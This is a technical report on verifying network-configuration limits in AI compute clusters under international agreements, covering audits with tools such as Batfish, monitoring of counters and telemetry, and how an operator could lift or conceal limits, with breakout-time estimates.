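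Kazemian and colleagues tried this on the backbone of Stanford University, which had 16 routers, 10 switches, more than 757,000 forwarding entries and 1,500 access rules. On a laptop, the software took about two and a half minutes to build its model and 13 seconds on average to check whether one part of the network could reach another. Checking a new segment for overlap with 500 existing ones took a few seconds, even when the new segment was more complex than any of Stanford's VLANs.

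They also found packets that could circulate endlessly between two VLANs. Each VLAN had its own loop protection, but neither covered traffic that a router passed from one VLAN to the other. A path between two pods can arise in the same way, even though every device looks correct to an auditor who reads the files one at a time.

This method uses forwarding tables copied from live devices, so it describes the network at one moment. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis* (Fogel, Fung and colleagues, 2015) introduced Batfish, which predicts the tables by simulating the routing protocols from the configuration files. An auditor can therefore also check what would happen if a cable failed. This matters because a backup route may join two separate pods when a link fails.

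Fogel and colleagues ran Batfish on the networks of two universities, whose operators knew of no faults. They reported 191 violations of three consistency rules, and the operators confirmed that 119 of these caused behaviour they didn't want. In one of the confirmed cases, an engineer had mistyped the name of a filter on a Cisco router. The router permits everything if the named filter doesn't exist, but an auditor skimming the file would have thought a filter was in place.

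The original Batfish needed almost four hours to compute the forwarding tables of one university's network. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) reports that a newer version does this about a thousand times faster. The developers tested it on 11 real networks of 75 to 2,735 devices, and the analysis took minutes even on those with thousands. These are their own measurements, but many large companies use the tool.

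The original Batfish checks only the conditions its user supplies. Beckett, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *A General Approach to Network Configuration Verification*, instead search all the stable states a network's configuration allows, and they found 120 violations in 152 networks at a large cloud provider. In 2019 Microsoft's engineers described a third approach, which they use in Azure data centres. Because those networks have a regular layout, software can work out what each switch's forwarding table should contain and check the switches one at a time, without a snapshot of the whole network. AI clusters usually have a regular layout too, so the approach should suit them.

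These tools can therefore handle the scale of a cluster with hundreds of switches. However, the systems that Brown and colleagues name include Ethernet switches, firewalls, load balancers and cloud networks, but not InfiniBand or NVLink, so an auditor would probably have to add InfiniBand and NVLink partitions separately. The tools also calculate where packets can go but not how fast, and Kazemian and colleagues deliberately left reserved bandwidth out of their model. The auditor has to use port speeds and rate limits to work out the capacity of each path the software finds.

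### An audit of four pods

A hypothetical cluster has 16 servers, grouped into pods of four, with eight GPUs per server. Every GPU has a 400 Gb/s back-end port. Each server also has a 100 Gb/s front-end port, a 200 Gb/s storage port and a 1 Gb/s management port.

As in Nokia's 128-GPU block, the cluster has eight leaf switches. Each leaf connects to one back-end port on every server, so all four pods share every leaf and only VLANs separate the pods. The leaves have no cables to a spine. Three more switches carry the front-end, storage and management traffic.

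The parties have agreed on Lucid Computing's cap of 1 Gb/s per pod in each direction. The approved design gives each of the pod's four servers 250 Mb/s, with 240 Mb/s for the front-end port and 10 Mb/s for the management port. An access list blocks the storage ports except when the operator is loading a model.

1. **Reconcile the inventory.** The design lists 16 servers, 11 switches and 176 server cables: 128 for the back-end network and 16 for each of the other three. The auditor counts them on site and matches every cable to a port in the switches' files. There is a twelfth switch in the room, an unplugged spare, which the auditor records and seals.

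2. **Parse the files.** The auditor loads the settings of all 11 switches and 16 servers and lists every line that the software can't interpret, because a line it skips might open a path. The auditor also compares the layers. On the front-end switch, the running configuration limits server 2, in pod A, to 240 Mb/s. The saved configuration still has a limit of 10 Gb/s from the day of installation. On the storage switch, pod D's ports refer to an access list under a name that doesn't exist, and this model of switch then permits everything.

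3. **Compute the permitted paths.** Four pods make 12 ordered pairs. For each pair, the auditor asks whether any packet from any port in the first pod can reach any port in the second. The answer should always be no, but pods B and C can reach each other. Someone has put one back-end port of server 9, which belongs to pod C, into pod B's VLAN. The auditor also asks which shared services each pod can reach. All four can reach the load balancer, and pod D can also reach the storage system.

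4. **Add up the capacities.** The table totals every path across each pod's boundary, in Gb/s. The figures are the same in both directions, after the auditor has checked that every limit has a counterpart for the opposite direction.

| Path | Pod A | Pod B | Pod C | Pod D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front-end ports, 4 × 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Management ports, 4 × 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
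| Back-end port in the wrong VLAN | 0 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Storage ports without an access list, 4 × 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| **Total** | **1** | **401** | **401** | **801** |

5. **Compare with the cap.** Pod A is exactly at the cap. Pods B and C exceed it 401 times over, and pod D 801 times.

6. **List the exceptions.** Each entry gives the device, the line, the path that the line opens and the capacity of that path. The operator explains and corrects each one, and the auditor collects the files again and repeats the calculation.

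Pod A also goes on the list, because its total would be 10.76 Gb/s after a restart of the front-end switch. The auditor should also record how much traffic each pod could exchange if someone removed every limit. Here that is about 14 Tb/s, nearly all of it through the back-end ports.

Each of these faults is one line in one file and could be an honest mistake, but the effects are large. The misplaced port carries 50 GB/s, nearly 4,000 times the bandwidth Scher and Thiergart calculated that their low-communication training run needs. Pod D's open path is less worrying than its capacity suggests, because no other pod can reach the storage system to read what D writes there. The auditor still counts the path's full capacity, because the storage system may have connections the auditor hasn't seen.

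The questions in the third step need precise wording because, as Brown and colleagues note, a request such as "these hosts should reach those hosts" can mean that all of them should, or only some. For a configuration limit, the auditor wants the strictest version, that no packet from any machine in one pod reaches any machine in another. This version will also turn up results that would ordinarily be harmless, such as a switch that lets through packets with forged source addresses, which no honest server would send. Network engineers find such results a nuisance, but an auditor should keep them, because a violator with root access can send any packets it likes.

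### What the audit takes for granted

The result is reliable only if the inventory is complete, the files are accurate and the software's model behaves like the real devices.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking the uses of AI chips that a state has declared from checking that there are no undeclared uses. An audit of network equipment needs the same division. Analysing configuration files covers only the devices whose files the auditor receives. If someone runs a cable directly from a network card in pod A to one in pod B, the link bypasses the switches, so it doesn't appear in their files. To find it, the auditor has to inspect the cabling behind the servers or query each server for its active ports.

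Some cross-checks take little effort. Switches record the hardware address of every device that sends them traffic, so an address missing from the inventory points to an unlisted machine. Most switches can also report which device is at the other end of each cable, and the two ends should agree. Finding a hidden room of equipment, or a second site, needs other methods. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list ten in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, including satellite images, energy monitoring and customs records. They mention networking limits among the rules an agreement might set for data centres, and propose inspections to check compliance. They think inspections could probably detect forbidden training only if the chips kept logs of their activity. An audit of settings shows only which exchanges were possible, not what the chips did.

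The second assumption, that the files are true, is the weakest when the prover has a reason to cheat. If someone edits the files before handing them over and keeps them consistent with each other, the analysis will describe a network that differs from the real one. The auditor can rule out such edits by collecting the settings directly from the devices at a time the auditor chooses, but a device's software could still report false settings.

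The third assumption can fail even when everyone is honest. At one of the universities that Fogel and colleagues studied, Batfish modeled each VLAN interface as one physical port, when some corresponded to several. It therefore missed connections that existed and underestimated how many backup paths the network had, which is the dangerous direction of error for a verifier.

Brown and colleagues report that most such errors come from behaviour that vendors don't document, such as what a router does when a rule refers to a policy that nobody has defined. Since 2019 they have built small test networks with real device software and compared its behaviour with the model's. They say this has greatly reduced errors but gives no guarantee. They find that an imperfect model is still useful because it can find serious mistakes. That is true for an engineer hunting for faults, but a verifier wants to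 show that no path exists, and a single gap in the model can make that conclusion wrong.

A traffic test covers part of this gap. With the operator's agreement, the auditor can have the servers in a pod send as much as they can for a minute and measure what arrives outside. With a 1 Gb/s cap and a burst allowance of 125 MB, no more than about 7.6 GB should get through. The auditor can also send packets from pod B to pod C and confirm that none arrive. A test exercises the real chip, with its rounded rates and full tables. It covers only the packets that someone thought to send, so the auditor also needs the software, which covers every packet but only in its model.

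A smaller problem is that reading every device takes a while, and if settings change in the meantime, the collected files can describe a combination that never existed. *Real time Network Policy Checking Using Header Space Analysis*, by Kazemian, Chang and colleagues, cites this delay and the time the analysis takes as the reason older tools couldn't check networks in real time. For a single audit, stopping configuration changes for an hour is enough. Catching changes made after the auditor leaves requires repeated checks.

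### What the files give away

Configuration files are easier to share than models, data or code, but they are still sensitive. They show how the network is laid out, which addresses its machines use, which software versions it runs and how many GPUs it has. They may also contain passwords, encryption keys or customer names. All of this would be useful to someone planning to steal model weights.

Researchers already meet this reluctance. Kazemian and colleagues withheld Stanford's exact addresses and ports for privacy, and the universities that worked with Fogel and colleagues asked to stay anonymous. The stakes are higher between rival states. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe a trade-off between transparency and security, in which the openness that proves a state's compliance is thought to make it less secure. They call this trade-off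 the central political challenge for some agreements.

Redaction solves part of the problem. The operator can delete passwords and keys, which have little bearing on where packets can go, and replace device and customer names, as long as each name always gets the same replacement. Addresses are harder because rules often apply to whole blocks of them. If the operator replaces each address at random, a rule that permits a block will no longer match the machines in it. The replacement has to preserve shared beginnings, so two addresses with the same first 20 bits, for example, must still share their first 20 bits afterward. The analysis then gives the same answer as it would on the original settings.

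This treatment still reveals the layout and the cluster's size, which the verifier needs to count the paths. The parties can reveal less by limiting the files to the equipment that the agreement covers, but hiding how many ports a pod has would defeat the audit.

Redaction also gives the prover a chance to change a rule while hiding a name. To guard against this, the prover can give the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of each original file when it is collected. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character of the file. It reveals nothing useful about the file if the prover mixes in a secret random number. The auditor later picks a few devices at random, views their original files and secret numbers on site, and checks the originals against both the fingerprints and the redacted copies.

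Alternatively, the files can stay in the facility, and the auditor can run Batfish on them there. Batfish is publicly available, so both sides can inspect it beforehand and agree on which queries to run. The auditor takes out only the results, which are each pod's total, the cap and the list of exceptions, with code names for the devices.

The weak point is the computer that runs the analysis, since a prover who controls it could alter the results. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre, verified by both sides, that would run private computations for many kinds of check. A configuration audit needs much less computing power. Kazemian and colleagues analysed Stanford's network on an ordinary laptop, so the two sides could buy a few laptops together, choose one at random, inspect it and never let it leave the site.

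The operator will still have to disclose some settings when the software finds an exception. If it reports a path from pod B to pod C and the operator insists that the path is harmless, the auditor has to see the configuration lines that create it, and probably the settings of the surrounding devices. The parties should agree in advance how much of a file the auditor may open to settle a dispute, because an operator with an unexplained path has an incentive to call the rest confidential.

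## Checking that the settings stay in force

An audit shows what a cluster's settings permitted when the auditor collected them. Between audits, an administrator can raise a shaper's rate with one command and later lower it again, and the second audit will look the same as the first. The prover's claim usually covers months, so the verifier needs evidence about the time between visits.

### How often to look

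The simplest way to check that the settings stay in force is scheduled polling, in which a program regularly collects the settings from every device and lists any that differ from the approved ones. Engineers call these differences drift, whether deliberate or accidental.

If the program takes a snapshot every T hours and someone lifts a limit for d hours, starting at a time unrelated to the schedule, a snapshot catches the change with probability d/T, or with certainty if d is at least T. The table gives this probability for several intervals. Standards for the North American electricity grid and for payment networks use the last two intervals.

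| Time between snapshots | Limit off for 10 minutes | 1 hour | 1 day | 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 17% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 day | 0.7% | 4% | 100% | 100% |
| 35 days | 0.02% | 0.1% | 3% | 20% |
| 6 months | 0.004% | 0.02% | 0.5% | 4% |

If snapshots are taken at a fixed interval T, a prover who knows the schedule can fit any change shorter than T between two of them undetected. The verifier should therefore choose the times at random. Taking one snapshot at a random moment in every clock hour is still certain to catch a change that lasts two hours, because such a change always covers at least one whole clock hour.

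A violator who trains across pods has to lift the limit many times, so random snapshots are more likely to catch the violation. If the limit is off for a fraction f of the time, the probability that at least one of n random snapshots is taken while it is off is 1 − (1 − f)^n. In the low-communication run that Scher and Thiergart modelled, the pods exchange updates about every ten minutes. A violator with fast ports might need only five seconds for each exchange, so the limit would be off about 0.8% of the time. One random snapshot a day would have a 22% chance of catching this within 30 days, and one an hour would have a 99.7% chance.

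### Reading the byte counters

Byte counters catch short changes regardless of when they are read, because their totals include everything sent between readings. If the counters record 12 TB in a day for a pod with a 1 Gb/s cap, which allows at most 10.8 TB, the cap was off for at least part of that day.

A violator that lifted the cap but kept the day's total under 10.8 TB would gain little more than a generous burst allowance would give it. Reading the counters daily therefore restricts a violator almost as much as the shaper does, provided that someone acts on the readings.

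The main weakness of a counter is that an administrator can reset it to zero, and a restart does the same. A reset erases only the count of traffic since the last reading, but a 400 Gb/s port can send 3 TB in a minute, more than three full uncompressed updates of Llama 3.1 405B. Even with a reading every minute, the verifier therefore needs an explanation for every reset. The counter at the other end of the cable helps, because it should show the same traffic and doesn't reset at the same time.

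Replacing a network card also resets the count to zero. The operator should take a last reading before removing the old card. If the card is too broken to read, the switch port it was connected to still has the total.

The collector also has to read the right counter. Many devices still offer old 32-bit counters next to 64-bit ones. A 32-bit byte counter starts again from zero after 4.3 GB, which takes 34 seconds at 1 Gb/s and less than a tenth of a second at 400 Gb/s. At 400 Gb/s, a 64-bit counter would take more than 11 years to start again. InfiniBand ports count data in units of four bytes, so an auditor who reads the figure as bytes will record only a quarter of the real traffic.

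### Learning of changes as they happen

Counters record the traffic but don't show which setting changed or who changed it. The operator's own management tools can supply that.

With streaming telemetry, each device sends its values to a collector without waiting for a request. The gNMI protocol can send a value at regular intervals or whenever it changes. Sending every change reveals even a shaper that was off for only a few seconds. But in this mode, a device whose settings haven't changed sends nothing, so the collector can't distinguish it from a device whose feed someone has cut. The collector should therefore request a heartbeat, which repeats the current value at fixed intervals, and treat a missing one as a gap in the record.

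Devices can also send a notification when someone edits the configuration. On switches that support NETCONF's standard notification, the message identifies the user and the part of the configuration that changed. Receivers usually don't acknowledge older SNMP notifications, so a message can be lost unnoticed unless the sender numbers them.

Administrator command logs add a history of changes to the settings. Large operators often have administrators log in through a central server that records each command with a name and a time. The log includes commands that someone reversed a minute later, and it is on a different machine from the switch, so someone who controls only the switch cannot delete the entry. There are too many entries for people to read, so the review has to be automated. *Your Journey Through Key New PCI DSS v4.x Requirements* (Young, 2024) includes automated log reviews among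 the newer requirements for payment networks. The log records only changes made through the normal login, and someone with root access may have other ways in.

All these methods need a fixed baseline. After a successful audit, the two parties can each sign a cryptographic fingerprint of every device's approved settings, so neither can later alter the baseline without the other noticing. At each poll, software removes lines that change by themselves, such as timestamps, then computes a new fingerprint and compares it with the signed one. If they match, only the fingerprint has to leave the site. If they differ, the software lists the changed lines and runs the path analysis again, because many edits, such as a corrected port label, open no path.

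A fingerprint works for the saved and running configurations but not for the operational state, which changes constantly. For the operational state, the baseline has to list the expected values, such as the negotiated speed of each port and the rate of each active shaper. Checking these values matters because they can change without anyone editing the configuration, as with the Cumulus Linux update that changed how auto-negotiation works.

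Continuous monitoring also reveals more about a company than a single audit does. Counter readings taken every few seconds show when its customers are busy and how fast its business is growing. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that traffic reports could also leak some information about the models. To limit these disclosures, the parties can keep the detailed readings on site under joint control and send out only daily totals and the list of exceptions.

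### The July 2026 monitor

Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype covers the counting part of this. A monitoring agent, a small program on each server, counted the bytes and packets sent between the servers. It took the 15-second readings used for the two alerts, at 1 MB/s and 2 GB an hour, and passed them to Prometheus, a widely used open-source database for measurements over time.

Under this procedure, the verifier specifies how often the agent should report, and the prover provides a live dashboard, regular reports or both. The prover's attestation must claim that the agent covers every link between servers.

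The prototype couldn't support that claim because it watched only the connections that carried the test traffic, and the test servers had no InfiniBand or NVLink. Extending the agent to InfiniBand looks straightforward. Zhang's *Monitoring IB Counters with Prometheus and Grafana* describes sending InfiniBand port counters to Prometheus on clusters of H100 servers to find faulty ports that slow training.

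Operators tend to monitor only the networks they use. NVIDIA advises one kind of cluster operator to leave out its monitoring tools for Ethernet and NVLink until those networks are in use. This saves the operator work, but a verifier needs unused networks to be monitored. A back-end port that should be disabled is the easiest one to monitor, because any traffic on it is a breach and no one has to choose a threshold.

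A violator that times its exchanges to fall between samples will still set off the hourly alert unless it also compresses its updates. One update of the experiment's 8-billion-weight model is about 16 GB, and the 146-fold compression that Lidin and colleagues achieved would reduce it to about 110 MB. Fifteen such exchanges an hour would total about 1.6 GB, and every five-minute average would stay below 0.75 MB/s.

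The agent would be more useful to a verifier with two more alerts. One is needed for missing samples, because an agent that has stopped working never reports a high reading. The other is needed for drops in a counter, because the usual Prometheus functions treat a drop as an ordinary restart and carry on adding.

### Precedents from electricity and payments

Two industries already require repeated checks of network settings. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory security standards for companies that run the grid. The version now in force, CIP-010-4, requires these companies to record a baseline for their important control systems and check the most critical ones against it at least every 35 days.

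In March 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the US energy regulator, approved a replacement, NERC's *CIP-010-5*, which becomes mandatory in 2028. It keeps the 35-day interval but covers only changes that alter the behaviour of security controls. Companies must watch for unauthorised changes to software and firmware, login methods, settings that affect which machines can reach a system over the network, and settings for security logs and alerts. A verifier should also monitor the log and alert settings, because an administrator who wants to hide a change may turn off the logging first. Otherwise, the older full baseline suits a verifier better, since a change that looks unrelated to security can still open a path between pods.

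Grid companies also have to monitor traffic. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *A Tale of Two Baselines* (2025) contrasts the configuration baseline in CIP-010-4 with the traffic baseline in CIP-015-1, a newer standard under which companies record normal traffic inside their networks. These baselines correspond to the two checks a verifier needs, one on settings and one on traffic counters.

Payment networks follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024). Version 4.0.1 was still current in summer 2026, when the council asked for comments on it. According to WithPCI's *1.2.7 Configurations of NSCs are reviewed at least once every six months*, an unofficial copy of the standard's text, companies must review the configurations of their firewalls and similar controls at least every six months to confirm that they are relevant and effective.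 Another rule in WithPCI's copy requires configuration files to match the active settings. The front-end switch in the four-pod audit would break that rule, because its saved file still had the old limit of 10 Gb/s.

PCI DSS also requires companies that rely on segmentation to test it by trying to break through it at least once a year and after significant changes. Service providers, which handle card data for other companies, must do this every six months and after any change to the segmentation, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls*.

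These intervals work well for catching mistakes, because a mistyped filter stays in place until someone finds it, and a check every 35 days will find it within 35 days. But a deliberate change lasts only as long as the operator needs it. A violator who lifted a limit for one day would have a 97% chance of escaping 35-day checks and a more than 99% chance of escaping six-monthly reviews, even without knowing the schedule. The verifier can borrow these standards' procedures but needs much shorter intervals.

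### When the audited party may want to deceive

A grid company or a bank usually wants its checks to work, because it is the victim if an intruder changes its settings. Regulators can therefore leave much of the work to the company. Under CIP-010-5, for example, the company defines which security controls the monitoring rule covers, runs the monitoring tools, and keeps the evidence for three years so that auditors can examine it.

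Under the harder standard that Baker and colleagues set for international agreements, verification should work even against states determined to conceal violations. A state that lifts its own limits is in the same position as an intruder, except that it also keeps the records. It could take its time editing three years of logs before handing them over. The verifier should therefore receive the records, or at least signed fingerprints of them, within minutes. The state would then have to falsify each record as it was made, before knowing what the verifier would ask about. The verifier should also choose the polling times and run its own collector.

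A regulator can usually fine a company or compel it to produce missing records, but no one may be able to do the same to a state. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as nuclear inspectors do, and having the agreement define the refusal itself as a procedural violation. For configuration limits, a cluster could then be in breach if its telemetry stopped for longer than an agreed time, whatever the cause.

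The dispute over CIP-010-5 shows how exceptions can weaken even a cooperative system. NERC proposed letting a company exempt a device from a requirement if the company could show that the device was incapable of meeting it. In *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), the order that approved the standard, FERC accepted the exception but rejected the argument that audits and spot checks were enough oversight. It ordered NERC to write clear criteria for exceptions, require companies to report each one and the safeguard they use instead, and report totals to the commission every year.

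A prover could easily claim that a device can't report its settings, for instance that a certain switch can't report its shapers. The agreement should require the prover to list every such device in advance and offer another check, such as a counter at the other end of each cable.

Command logs also help a verifier because they record who entered each command. Baker and colleagues include interviews and whistleblower programmes among their independent layers of verification, and they note that whistleblower programmes depend on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. With a log, interviewers can ask an engineer why he changed a particular port on a particular night. A state could coach its engineers, but their answers would have to agree with the log, the counters and one another.

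### False alarms

Clusters that comply with the limits also produce alarms. If each of 1,000 pods sets off a false alarm once every three years, the verifier receives about one a day. Inspectors who find a harmless explanation every day may stop looking carefully, and a violator could try to make its changes look like the usual faults.

Failing links are one source of repeated alerts. A worn cable or dirty connector can make a link keep dropping and returning, which engineers call flapping. NVIDIA's *NIC Health Monitor* treats three or more drops in ten minutes as flapping and waits for the link to stabilise, so that the alert doesn't switch on and off. A verifier can group alerts in the same way but should keep a record of every underlying event, because suppressing a burst of alerts could hide a deliberate change.

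Replacements are more dangerous because a new switch usually arrives with factory settings, which include no shaper and often put every port in the same VLAN. If an engineer connects the cables before loading the approved settings, the pods can reach each other at full speed in the meantime. The operator should load and check the settings before connecting any pod. The new switch's hardware address will also look like an unlisted machine until someone updates the inventory.

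Maintenance often requires engineers to reroute traffic or open access that the limits normally block. Loading a model causes the largest disturbance. Llama 3.1 405B is 812 GB, about 400 times the hourly threshold of the July 2026 monitor. Raising the threshold to allow this would make the alert useless for the rest of the month, so the parties need a way to tell expected disturbances from unexplained ones.

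### A rule for declared changes

Both industries' standards suggest the outline of a rule. CIP-010-5 requires companies to authorise relevant changes and then verify that the altered controls still work, and PCI DSS requires service providers to test segmentation again after changing it. A rule for configuration limits could work as follows, with numbers that the parties would adjust:

1. The operator sends the verifier a signed notice before the change. It lists the devices, the old and new settings, the reason, the start, the latest end, and the number of bytes the operator expects to cross the uplink in each direction.
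2. The verifier's software accepts the notice automatically if it stays within agreed limits. At most 2% of pods may have an open limit at once, and no pod may have one twice within 30 days, except for repairs.
3. Counters, telemetry and command logs keep running during the change. If a device has to restart, the counters at the other ends of its cables cover the gap.
4. When the change ends, the collector compares the settings with the baseline and the traffic with the notice. If a setting is meant to stay changed, the software repeats the path analysis and both parties sign a new baseline.
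5. In an emergency, the operator may act first and send the notice within an hour. It keeps the failed part for inspection.
6. Any change or excess traffic without a notice is an incident. The operator has a day to explain it with evidence, and an unexplained incident leads to an inspection.

Automatic acceptance lets an engineer make a repair without waiting for a foreign official to approve it, while the limits keep the operator from using declared changes to train a model. If the operator opens 2% of the pods each day in rotation, each pod opens once every 50 days. A pod that could exchange updates only then would run about 700,000 steps between exchanges at Llama's pace, far more than any low-communication method can tolerate. The 30-day rule prevents the operator from opening the same pods every day to train on them. How long each opening may last depends on how much a violator could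 do with it.

The emergency exception needs its own limit because an operator could claim an emergency every night. The verifier can compare how often the operator claims emergencies with its past failure rate and inspect the parts that supposedly failed.

The notice has to cover traffic in both directions. To load Llama 3.1 405B, for example, the operator would declare 812 GB going in and a small amount coming out, mostly acknowledgements. Allowing 1% for these would let 8 GB out, which is the size of a compressed update in Scher and Thiergart's low-communication run. The parties should measure how much a real loading session sends out and set the allowance just above that. They can also require a gap of several weeks between loads to the same pod, so that an update hidden in the acknowledgements would be of little use.

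## What an operator with root access can undo, and how fast

A rule for declared changes works only while the operator declares them. Anyone with root access to the switches and network cards can lift the limits without a notice, and may also be able to make the devices report that nothing has changed. The argument for this has five premises:

1. The equipment can carry more traffic than its settings allow. This is part of the definition of a configuration limit. In the four-pod audit, each pod had a cap of 1 Gb/s on ports that could carry about 14 Tb/s.
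2. The limit is stored data. Raising it changes a few values in a device's memory, and nobody has to touch a cable.
3. The prover's administrators can rewrite that data. They need this access to run the network at all.
4. Administrators of large networks have central tools that send one change to thousands of devices.
5. The devices that enforce the limits also produce the settings, counters and logs that the auditor reads, and root access extends to the software that produces them.

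An agreement can make the third premise false by taking sole control of the settings away from the prover. Otherwise, the prover can lift the limits quickly with central tools and can hide the change because it controls the reports. A safeguard can remove one of these abilities without removing the other. If the verifier owned a traffic counter on a pod's uplink, the prover could still raise the cap in seconds, but the counter would record the extra traffic. If an inspector unplugged the back-end cables, the prover would need many hours of manual work to restore the network, but the switches' reports would be no more trustworthy than before.

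### How fast a change spreads

On 4 October 2021 one command disconnected all of Facebook's data centres from each other and from the internet. According to Facebook (2021), now Meta, the command was meant to check available capacity on the backbone, the fibre network that joins the sites, during routine maintenance, but it shut down every connection. Facebook had a tool to audit such commands and block dangerous ones, but a bug let this one through.

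A single remote command had changed the whole network, but repairing the damage was much slower. The engineers' remote access had failed along with the network, so Facebook had to send people to the data centres. They then had to follow special security procedures, because Facebook had deliberately made its routers hard to modify, even for someone standing next to them.

A similar mistake at Rogers, a Canadian telecoms company, cut off more than 12 million customers for about 26 hours in July 2022. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review, found that staff tidying up the routers' configuration files had deleted an access-list filter that controlled how much routing information reached the core of the network. The core routers crashed within minutes.

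Rogers also had a process for reviewing changes. The deletion was part of the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade, which the company had first rated high risk. After the earlier phases went well, its risk algorithm reduced the sixth phase's rating to low, so the change skipped the extra approvals and laboratory tests. A verifier's software could fail in the same way if it relaxed its checks after a run of harmless changes, and a violator could make those harmless changes on purpose.

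Cloudflare runs a network in hundreds of cities that protects and speeds up other companies' websites. Its *Code Orange* (2025) reports that when a customer adds a security rule, the rule reaches 90% of Cloudflare's servers within seconds. The same system, which Cloudflare's engineers also used, spread two faulty changes that caused outages in November and December 2025. In December, Cloudflare had rolled out one change gradually, then used the faster system to turn off an internal testing tool that it didn't need. Turning off the tool took effect on every server within seconds and triggered the outage.

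After these failures, Cloudflare decided to release configuration changes in stages, as it already did with new software, and to reverse them automatically if a stage went wrong. It also concluded that near-instant changes are rarely necessary, so a verifier could reasonably ask a compliant operator to accept slower ones. Staged release protects against mistakes, but the operator controls it, so an operator that wants to lift its limits can bypass it.

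None of these networks was an AI cluster, and breaking a network is easier than making one work well. Removing a rate limit or an access list requires no further steps. Changing a port's speed interrupts the link while the two ends agree on the new speed, and changing an NVLink partition requires the operator to reset the GPUs or restart the servers. The operator also has to stop serving users and load the training software and data. Changing the settings would probably take minutes, since NVIDIA claims its InfiniBand software can divide tens of thousands of GPUs in minutes, and rejoining them should be no slower. Starting the training run might take hours.

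An operator that trained models on the cluster before the limits took effect could reload its old settings. A cluster that has never run at full speed might first need days or weeks of repairs, because faulty cables and cards may show up only under heavy traffic.

### Hiding the change

The outages are good evidence of speed, but customers noticed them at once. Concealment needs different evidence.

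Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their own monitoring "trivially spoofable in this implementation". They say that an average developer could mask violations without much effort, and that a state could do so even more easily. They did not test a prover that falsified the measurements.

Attackers have also replaced the software on network devices in the field. In 2015 the security company FireEye reported finding Cisco routers in four countries running modified operating software. A prover would have an easier task because it owns the devices and doesn't need to break in.

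Concealing a change is harder in practice when the verifier collects more evidence. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype, the prover has to falsify one stream of figures per server. With the checks described earlier, it has to falsify the settings, the counters at both ends of each cable and the command logs so that they all agree. A cluster of 440 racks with 72 back-end cables each has more than 31,000 of these cables, and one overlooked device could expose the change. However, the prover administers all these devices, so it could write software to keep their reports consistent.

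An operator with root access can't erase all the evidence of a change. Customers may notice slower answers if pods switch from serving to training, and engineers who know about the change may disclose it, though these signs are ambiguous or uncertain. There is strong support for the claim that an operator can lift limits quickly, but the claim that it could hide this for months from a verifier with good monitoring is plausible but untested.

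### Breakout time

A fast change is not dangerous by itself, because the prover still has to complete the training run. The breakout time is how long that takes once the limits are gone. In nuclear arms control, where the term comes from, it means the time a state would need to produce enough material for one bomb.

A proposal on the forum LessWrong, *AI breakout time*, argues for using this idea to set the terms of a pause in AI development. The agreement would set the permitted level so that a skilled team with ample resources would need at least a chosen length of time to reach gravely dangerous capabilities. The proposal prefers this to freezing development at today's frontier or limiting the number of GPUs. Its measure starts from capabilities, so it would also have to account for research progress. For a configuration limit, a simpler measure that counts only computing power is enough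 to show the main effects:

breakout time = computing work in the prohibited run ÷ the cluster's training speed

Lucid Computing uses a reference run of about 10^27 operations, enough to train its hypothetical 60-trillion-weight model on 40 trillion tokens. One GB200 rack without limits would take about 110 years to finish this run. If the work divides evenly, 440 racks would take 91 days and 4,400 racks would take about nine.

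Lifting the limits adds 0.05% to the 91 days if it takes an hour and about 1% if it takes a day, so a cluster under configuration limits has almost the same breakout time as one with no limits. The limits still matter because, as long as they hold, the prover can't do much of the work beforehand and has to start the run from nearly zero after lifting them.

The table shows how much of the run a prover could complete during an unnoticed gap.

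| Racks without limits | Breakout time | Done in one day | Done in 35 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 440 (about 32,000 GPUs) | 91 days | 1% | 38% |
| 1,000 (72,000 GPUs) | 40 days | 2.5% | 87% |
| 4,400 (about 317,000 GPUs) | 9 days | 11% | all of it |
| 10,000 (720,000 GPUs) | 4 days | 25% | all of it |

Checking every 35 days, as the electricity grid's rules require, would let any prover with more than about 1,150 racks finish the whole run between two checks.

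The small percentages can be misleading, because one day on 440 racks is about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, which is itself a large training run. Progress also accumulates, because the prover can save the partly trained model, restore the limits and continue later. Three unnoticed gaps of 35 days each would be enough for 440 racks to finish training.

Changing settings quickly matters more to a prover that trains in many short sessions. With 10,000 racks, the run needs about 96 hours of computing, which the prover could spread over 96 nights at one hour per night. If lifting and restoring the limits takes minutes, most of each hour goes into training. If it takes half a day each way, the prover has to leave the limits off for long periods, which a check is more likely to catch.

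Lucid Computing's figure assumes that the GPUs work at about 40% of their maximum speed, which matches the best published large runs. It makes no allowance for failures, so a real breakout would probably take longer. But newer racks are faster, and the breakout time covers only the work that needs fast links between pods. A prover can prepare data, write code and run small experiments while the limits are in force. It could also restore the limits after pre-training and do much of the reinforcement learning under them.

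### What counts as a violation

The breakout time also depends on the size of training run that the agreement prohibits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing or verifying international AI agreements. Four of them cap the computing used in training, two at 10^27 operations, one at 10^25 and one at 10^24.

By the same arithmetic, 440 racks would reach 10^25 operations in about 22 hours and 10^24 in about two hours. Real runs would take longer, because smaller models can't make good use of so many chips at once, since processing more text at each step helps less and less after a point. But they could still take days instead of months, and a verifier that checked monthly would learn of such a run only after it had finished.

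At a ceiling of 10^24, lifting the limits hardly matters, because a single rack could reach it in about 40 days without using its uplink. A single rack would need about 13 months to reach 10^25, so at that ceiling the limits make a large difference while they hold. That difference disappears within a day or a few days after the prover lifts them.

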